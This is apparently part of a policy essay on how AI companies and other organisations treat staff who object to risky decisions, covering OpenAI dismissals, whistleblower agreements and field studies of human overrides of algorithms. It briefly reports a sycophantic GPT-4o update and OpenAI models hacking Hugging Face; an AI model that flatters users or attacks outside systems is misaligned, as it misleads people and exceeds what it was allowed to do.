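In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some testers' unease. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews risks in the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Sycophancy does not fall into any of these categories, so the group's review of catastrophic risks was not designed to catch the problem.

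The testers also had no test result to cite. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, some of them had worried about changes in the model's tone and style. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no deployment evaluation that measured it.

OpenAI later promised to block launches on qualitative signals, including signs of deception, unreliability or a bad personality. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. In the inequality *p* × *b* > *c*, these changes raise *p* because a tester's impression now counts as grounds for stopping a launch, but they don't give testers the power to stop one. The same people could still weigh testers' impressions against the metrics and reach the same result, so the best evidence of change would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because of a tester's impression alone.

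### What an objector can lose

Employees of frontier AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares or similar rights that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Suppose a researcher gets $2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after one year, she loses the $1.5 million that has not vested. Even if she thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that she will be dismissed for objecting, her expected loss is $75,000. The maximum state penalty the company would face under SB 53 for retaliating against her is $10,000.

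Shares can also affect how colleagues see her. If a delay lowers the company's value, everyone who holds shares becomes poorer, and some of them may resent her for it even if no manager encourages them to.

She also has few other employers if she wants to work on the most capable models. Staff move between companies and the organisations that evaluate them, and a bad reputation can follow a researcher from one to another. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had earlier worked at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Their careers also show that a researcher can find safety work outside the largest companies, though it is unlikely to come with comparable shares.

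An employee on an American H-1B work visa who loses their job usually has at most 60 days to find another employer, change immigration status or leave the country. They therefore risk much more by raising an objection than a colleague who raises the same one as a US citizen.

Confidentiality terms also make it hard to support a concern in public, because the evidence is often confidential. A tester who says publicly that a model is dangerous may sound alarmist without persuasive test results, but including them may break her contract.

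These pressures are greatest on recent hires, who may also be the least used to the company's way of doing things and so the most likely to notice that something is wrong. A researcher with vested shares they can sell may be rich enough to resign on principle, which the caseworker in the benefits office could never afford to do.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

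An employee who withholds criticism to protect her job might expect to speak freely once she leaves, but the agreement required her to stay silent for life.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to do the following:

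- stop using agreements that prohibit criticism over risks;
- provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

The next month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the terms could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

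The first request has had the most success. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. The company also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from disclosing that it exists, which matters because a secret agreement is hard to challenge.

Progress on the second has been slower. OpenAI published a reporting policy in October 2024, but in July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) found that no other frontier AI company had done so. Later that year, Anthropic and xAI still described their policies as non-public in a survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*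 (2025) that Anthropic did list its three main reporting channels publicly. By March 2026 Anthropic had posted its full policy. But publication may not be enough, because AIWI has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy.

The companies have not granted the fourth request. Under OpenAI's policy, staff may go to a government authority without telling the company, but unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, is misconduct. Its appendix for the European Union notes that the law there protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an employee has reported a problem and nobody has acted in time. The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

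### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's distinction between authorities and other outsiders became important after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company brought in the evaluation organisation METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

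OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told a reporter that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to METR, or disclose what each person had done.

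The researchers set out their side in a letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They gave three different accounts:

- Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him orally, and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The letter describes internal policies as "being developed in real time" and maintains that he tried to follow them.
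- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it, that it failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident she told the executive within minutes.

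The three also denied being the source of a press leak about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. Evidence that could help settle this includes the written policy that applied in August, any instructions Korbak received about METR, and how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material. None of it was public when the two sides made their statements. The answer could also differ across the three cases, since an employer might be right about one person's emails and wrong about another's conversations.

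OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy. Details of how it builds or secures a model could help a competitor or an attacker, even if someone shared them with good intentions. The company may also have legal or privacy reasons not to publish what it found about three named people. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as normal.

Their colleagues may become more cautious whichever account is right. Suppose a researcher has ten kinds of contact with outside evaluators. Each is worth 1 to her, but one of them would get her dismissed, a loss of 50. If she knows which one is forbidden, she gives up only that one. If she does not know, each carries a 10 per cent chance of dismissal, and the expected loss of 5 outweighs the value of 1, so she gives up all ten, including the nine that the rule allows.

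If the three broke a real rule, as OpenAI says, colleagues who cannot tell which acts broke it may avoid anything similar. They have even more reason to do so if OpenAI punished work it had previously encouraged, as the researchers say. OpenAI's assurance that the dismissals were not about speaking out does not remove the doubt, because the same email to an evaluator can be both a safety warning and a disclosure of sensitive information. Nor does the reporting policy, which protects reports to government bodies and treats disclosure to third parties as misconduct only when it is "unauthorized". METR is not a government body.

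It is not known how much the dismissals have silenced staff. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had become concerned that their former coworkers were afraid to speak, and Wang warned that others "could be next, without being told why". They had all just lost their jobs, and no one has surveyed the remaining staff to test these views.

The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. The company could do this without discussing the three cases. It could list what staff may share with each evaluator, name someone who will answer questions within a day, and promise not to dismiss anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly. Such rules will matter more if OpenAI keeps Altman's September commitment to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, because staff would then speak to outsiders every day.

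### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to these concerns and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, describe the case as part of a pattern of silencing but say almost no one can prove it was retaliation.

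A dismissal soon after an objection looks suspicious but is weak evidence of retaliation. Someone whose job is to find problems with products may object every few weeks, so a dismissal at any time would come soon after an objection. Frequent objections also make retaliation easy to hide, because a short gap between objection and dismissal doesn't stand out.

An employer must investigate a discrimination complaint, and it cannot excuse the accused person just because she has criticised a launch. But a company that wanted to remove a critic could use such a complaint as a pretext. Outsiders could more easily tell the difference if someone with no connection to the launch investigated the complaint, and if the company could show that it had treated similar complaints against uncontroversial managers in the same way. Without that evidence, they cannot tell whether the complaint was a pretext,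 and other executives may decide not to object to a launch if anyone might have a grievance against them.

### What resignations show

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

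Some people resign after a fair hearing that went against them, so a resignation does not prove that internal routes failed. Coxon criticized two competing companies, and no officer or director at Anthropic could have changed what OpenAI did. Someone who objects to the whole enterprise, like the engineer at the payday lender, may have no request that a reporting channel could grant.

Robinson's criticism is more directly relevant to internal challenge. The person who leads the writing of safety reports is well placed to see how managers respond to unwelcome findings, and culture affects whether managers listen. Still, "broken" could mean fear, futility, haste or poor organisation, and each would need a different remedy.

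Resigning is expensive for anyone with unvested shares, which is a reason to believe that people who do it are sincere. Someone who has left can speak more freely but no longer sees new test results, cannot comment on the next risk report, and leaves one fewer sceptic among the staff. The number of public resignations cannot show how well internal routes work, because those who got their way have no reason to leave and many who gave up probably left without a statement. A company could learn more by having someone outside management ask every departing safety employee whether they had raised a concern, with whom, and what answer they got.

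### Signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

Many employees have openly disagreed with the direction of the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. The same researchers write that, until they were dismissed, OpenAI staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Their account is notable because they are in dispute with the company, and it counts against the idea that everyone there had long been too frightened to speak.

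Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone. If a company were willing to dismiss four people over a letter, each signatory would face a risk of about 1 per cent if 394 people signed, but about 31 per cent if only 13 did, as with the "Right to Warn" letter. A company that dismissed all 394 would also lose a large part of its expertise.

The petition was also an easier challenge for an employer to tolerate. It asked a government to act on the whole industry, so it did not accuse a particular manager of a bad decision or ask OpenAI to give up a launch while its competitors went ahead. A tester who thinks next week's model is unsafe cannot wait for hundreds of signatures, and usually only a few colleagues have seen the same results.

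## Whether more challenge improves decisions, and how to test protection

A tester who thinks next week's model is unsafe may be wrong, and so may a caseworker who thinks a fraud score is too high. An organisation that makes it safer to object will probably get more mistaken objections as well as more valid ones. If most of the extra objections are mistaken and all of them take effect, protection will make decisions worse. Several field studies suggest this is a serious risk.

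### Overrides that made decisions worse

An American car-parts retailer used software to flag products that sold too poorly to justify their shelf space, and its buyers rejected more than half of the flags. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial in which the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

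The buyers did much better with products that were new to the market, where their overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent. The software had no sales history for these products, but the buyers could ask their contacts at suppliers, who knew what car dealers were ordering. Most of the range was established or declining products, on which the buyers did worse than the software. They overrode it so often that fear can hardly have held them back, so the trial gives some idea of what happens when staff can override with little risk to themselves.

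Most bail judges in a large American city did no better than software that estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another crime. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of those to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge with the software at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them reoffend, even if she predicts well. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate it from the results of judges who released more people.

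On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than chance when they overrode the software, and only one in ten beat the software. These judges overrode about as often as the rest but differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

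People may also override to please someone. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes managers who could change a model's advice on what shops should stock. When they overrode it, they reduced the stock 7 per cent of the time for shops the company owned and 37 per cent of the time for independent shops, whose owners preferred to hold less. The independent shops often went without products that would probably have sold. Weitzner's model, in which employees override to look skilled, is another reason to expect bad overrides from people who are not afraid.

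Experience can make people less likely to reject good advice, but they may still do so. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* tested clinicians on ear images. The AI's diagnosis differed from their first answer in 499 cases. They rejected it in 104 of those, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of the 104. Professors and senior residents were right in 25 of their 56 rejections, while junior residents were right in 8 of 48.

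### Child-welfare workers who caught errors

In Allegheny County, a technical fault gave some referrals the wrong risk score, which let researchers compare the score that call workers saw with the correct one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the county introduced the software. Workers sent 66 per cent of the referrals labelled "mandatory screen-in" for investigation. Among those labelled because of the fault, they sent 57 per cent, even though ignoring the label required a supervisor's approval.

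The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the score was an underestimate and about 30 per cent otherwise. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, but only 15 per cent of the others, which suggests the workers' judgement was sound.

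The workers had two advantages. They could read the original records, which often contained the correct information, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. New staff who have always had a score might miss more errors. It is also easier to notice that software has left out a family's history than that it has given that history the wrong weight.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence about results, from a randomised trial with 4,681 cases. Child-protection teams in one American county could consult a risk score for some reported families but not for others, and could always depart from it. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21 per cent without increasing the overall rate of investigation. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score let them concentrate on changes in a family's circumstances.

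The researchers estimate that the teams did better with the score than the software would have done alone. This estimate depends on modelling because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the software decided. The trial tested the effect of giving people a score, so it doesn't show what effect protecting people who reject one would have.

Evidence from courts is less clear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that in the first randomised field trial, decisions made with a risk score had about as many errors as decisions made without one. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some, and reviewers and the AI together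 generally did better than either did alone.

People seem to add most when they have relevant information that the software lacks, such as the caseworker's letter from the refuge, rather than a vague feeling that claimants with new bank accounts are honest. An office could ask objectors what information the system might be missing, as long as it still hears those who can't yet answer.

### One thousand decisions

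Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Staff are good at telling the wrong decisions from the right ones, and override 60 per cent of the wrong ones (30) but only 5 per cent of the right ones (47.5 on average). But right decisions are so much more common that 61 per cent of the overrides are mistaken, and the number of wrong results rises from 50 to 67.5.

The overrides can still be worthwhile, but only if a missed error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a needless override (47.5 divided by 30). Leaving a woman in a refuge without money may well be that much worse than making one payment in error, but for a shop deciding whether to keep a brake pad in stock, the two mistakes may be about equally harmful.

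The extra overrides that protection brings may be wrong more often than overrides in general. If staff had previously overridden only when they were nearly certain, they might have corrected 15 errors and spoiled 5 right decisions. Protection would then have added 15 good overrides and 42.5 bad ones. Those additions would do more good than harm only if a missed error were more than about 2.8 times as harmful as a needless override.

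A quick second review can remove most of this harm. If the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the sound challenges and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, 27 good changes and 9.5 bad ones go through. Wrong results fall to 32.5, and the reviewer has to read only the 77.5 disputed files.

Real reviewers may be much less accurate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated an arrangement in which a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person settled any disagreement. They used more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong.

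| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | A missed error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overrides take effect | 30 | 47.5 | 1.6 needless overrides |
| Reviewer accepts 90% of sound and 20% of unsound challenges | 27 | 9.5 | 0.35 needless overrides |
| Reviewer accepts 47% of sound and 29% of unsound challenges | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0.98 needless overrides |

The less accurate reviewer stops more than half of the sound challenges. Leaving aside the resources review takes, the office would do better without this reviewer if a missed error did more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a needless override. For the more accurate reviewer, the threshold is about 12.7 times. But the second person in Berger and colleagues' simulation judged each case without reading the first person's reasons. A reviewer who has read the refuge's letter should do better, though the office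 would need to check this.

Zalando, an online fashion retailer, tested using software to filter overrides. Algorithms set most of its prices, and managers can override them with bigger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments. In the first, the company took the half of the managers' changes that it expected to perform worst and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days. Profit on the affected products was 237 per cent higher than where the changes took effect. In the second, with about 650,000 products, it blocked all changes in the test group for 13 days. This had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the changes it had expected to do well reduced profit.

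These results favour filtering overrides over accepting or banning them all. But Zalando's filter relied on the company's own forecasts of profit margins. In a benefits office, a filter based on the fraud model would tend to reject objections to that model, even correct ones. Profit over two weeks is also much easier to measure than fair treatment.

Staff can therefore have a protected right to challenge decisions without having an unchecked right to make them. In the example, staff need protection for all 77.5 challenges, including the 47.5 mistaken ones, because they cannot know in advance which challenges are mistaken. But a decision has to change only if the reviewer accepts the challenge. Where delay would do serious harm, the office can let the override take effect at once and review it afterwards.

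### Planting errors to see who objects

Staff may not believe in the protection a policy offers, or managers may not provide it. An organisation can test this by planting errors and watching what happens. Airport security already uses planted threats to keep staff alert. The EDPS describes software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they caught them.

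A test of protection has to track what happens after someone objects. In the benefits office, an auditor could write files for fictional claimants, so that no real claimant's payment depends on the test. The auditor would attach clearly wrong scores to the files, mix them into the queue and record whether the caseworker objected, whether her manager passed the objection on and whether anyone corrected the score.

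Hiding the names of a random half of the caseworkers from managers would show how much fear discourages objections. Suppose caseworkers whose names are hidden object to 60 of 100 planted errors, while the others object to 30 of 100. Being visible to managers would then halve the number of objections. With only ten planted errors in each group, a difference of six objections to three could easily be due to chance.

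Managers can make the test too easy by planting obvious mistakes that nobody minds hearing about, such as a wrong date of birth. The auditor should also plant errors that are awkward for the office, such as a run of files in which the model appears to penalise refuge residents. If managers warn staff that a test is coming, staff may object to everything. The auditor could detect this by including fictional files with correct scores. Individual results should stay out of appraisals, or caseworkers will start objecting to protect themselves against missing a planted error.

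Simulations are safer than live tests when a planted error could hurt someone. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation with 38 intensive care doctors, each taking part for about an hour. Such a simulation mainly tests whether doctors notice problems and are willing to act, but it cannot test whether their own hospital would punish them for doing so.

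### Counting good and bad overrides separately

Staff in the example override 7.75 per cent of decisions. If they overrode decisions at random at the same rate, they would correct about 4 errors and wrongly reverse about 74 correct decisions. An organisation therefore needs to measure the override rate separately for wrong and right outputs.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports separate results for when the AI was right and when it was wrong, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Participants who saw the AI's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. A single override rate would not have shown that they were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to reject the suggestion.

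Finding out whether the system was right is difficult because the office may never learn whether a claimant it refused to pay was genuine. *Man and machine* describes the same "selective label" problem in courts. It also warns that people may have aims the chosen measure leaves out, so an override that looks like a bad prediction may be a reasonable decision about fairness.

Staff could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the score. This would help, but the EDPS cautions that sampling finds errors only after they have done harm and can miss errors that affect small groups. If one claimant in 200 lives in a refuge, a random sample of 200 files has about a 37 per cent chance of including no refuge residents. The auditor should therefore take extra files from groups the model may treat badly.

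Managers can make both rates look better by choosing sympathetic auditors or by deciding themselves what counts as a right answer. They can also record overrides as data corrections, and staff can avoid an override by changing the answers they enter, as some advisers in Poland did. The auditor should come from outside the team that runs the system and should also check changes to the inputs. Even accurate rates do not show what caused a problem.

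### Replies and careers

The time an organisation takes to reply shows whether people with the power to act are dealing with objections. It should run from the first written objection to a decision with reasons. Managers can shorten the recorded time by counting from a later date, sending a standard refusal or persuading staff not to put objections in writing. They can also leave open cases out of the average, so an office that answers eight of ten objections in 5 days each can report an average of 5 days even if the other two are still open after 200 days.

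An organization would do better to publish the share of objections still unanswered after a fixed period, and to have an outsider check whether a sample of replies addresses the objectors' reasons. For a model launch, the important deadline is the launch itself, so the company should record whether the person who approved the release had answered each objection by then.

Retaliation may appear only later, in pay and promotion. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* reports research from two German business schools which found that workers often suffer penalties for disregarding an AI's recommendation, even when their own decisions are better. An employer can look for delayed retaliation by matching each challenger with colleagues who had the same job, grade, length of service and appraisals before the challenge. It should then follow both groups for several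 years, including people who leave.

The appraisals used for matching should predate the challenge. Suppose a manager gives a caseworker a poor appraisal for challenging a decision, and the employer then compares her with colleagues who also had poor appraisals that year. Her treatment will seem normal because the comparison has removed the harm it was meant to detect. An employer could also promote a few well-known challengers to improve the average, or maintain challengers' pay while giving them worse work, so the follow-up should cover duties and training as well.

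Small numbers limit what such a comparison can establish. If 4 of 40 challengers win promotion, compared with 8 of 40 matched colleagues, the difference could easily be chance. The same rates in groups of 400, with 40 promotions against 80, would be much harder to dismiss as chance. Few organisations have 400 challengers, so an outside body might have to combine records from several employers, which would also make individuals harder to identify.

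Matching also cannot remove every difference between people who object and people who do not. Those who object may be unusually confident or have other job offers, and so would have done well anyway. Their success could hide retaliation, and the employer would learn little from it about what would happen to a more vulnerable colleague.

### Why an override target would fail

An employer that finds too few overrides may be tempted to set a target. Suppose the office in the example orders staff to override 10 per cent of decisions, which requires another 22.5 overrides. Staff have already overridden every decision they doubted, and only 20 errors remain among the other 922.5 decisions. If they choose at random, the extra overrides will correct about half an error and reverse about 22 correct decisions.

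The target would have the same fault as the reported targets at naviHealth, because it would also ignore whether an override was right. A caseworker who agreed with a correct score could now be at risk for agreeing too often. She would also have a reason to choose overrides nobody would notice, which would do little for the women in the refuge.

Targets for reducing overrides have the same weakness. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* treats a fall in clinicians' override rate from 87.64 to 33.29 per cent as a success. That may be right, but the rate would also have fallen if clinicians had become afraid to disagree. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) notes that clinicians override between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts across studies, and argues that developers should learn from these disagreements instead of trying to minimise them.

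The right number of overrides also changes when the system changes. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research that included about 575,000 observations from a retailer. Managers generally corrected errors in the forecasts and made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved. A fixed target would have penalised them for responding sensibly to better software. An employer can still publish its override rate if it separates good overrides from bad ones and does not tie anyone's pay to the total.
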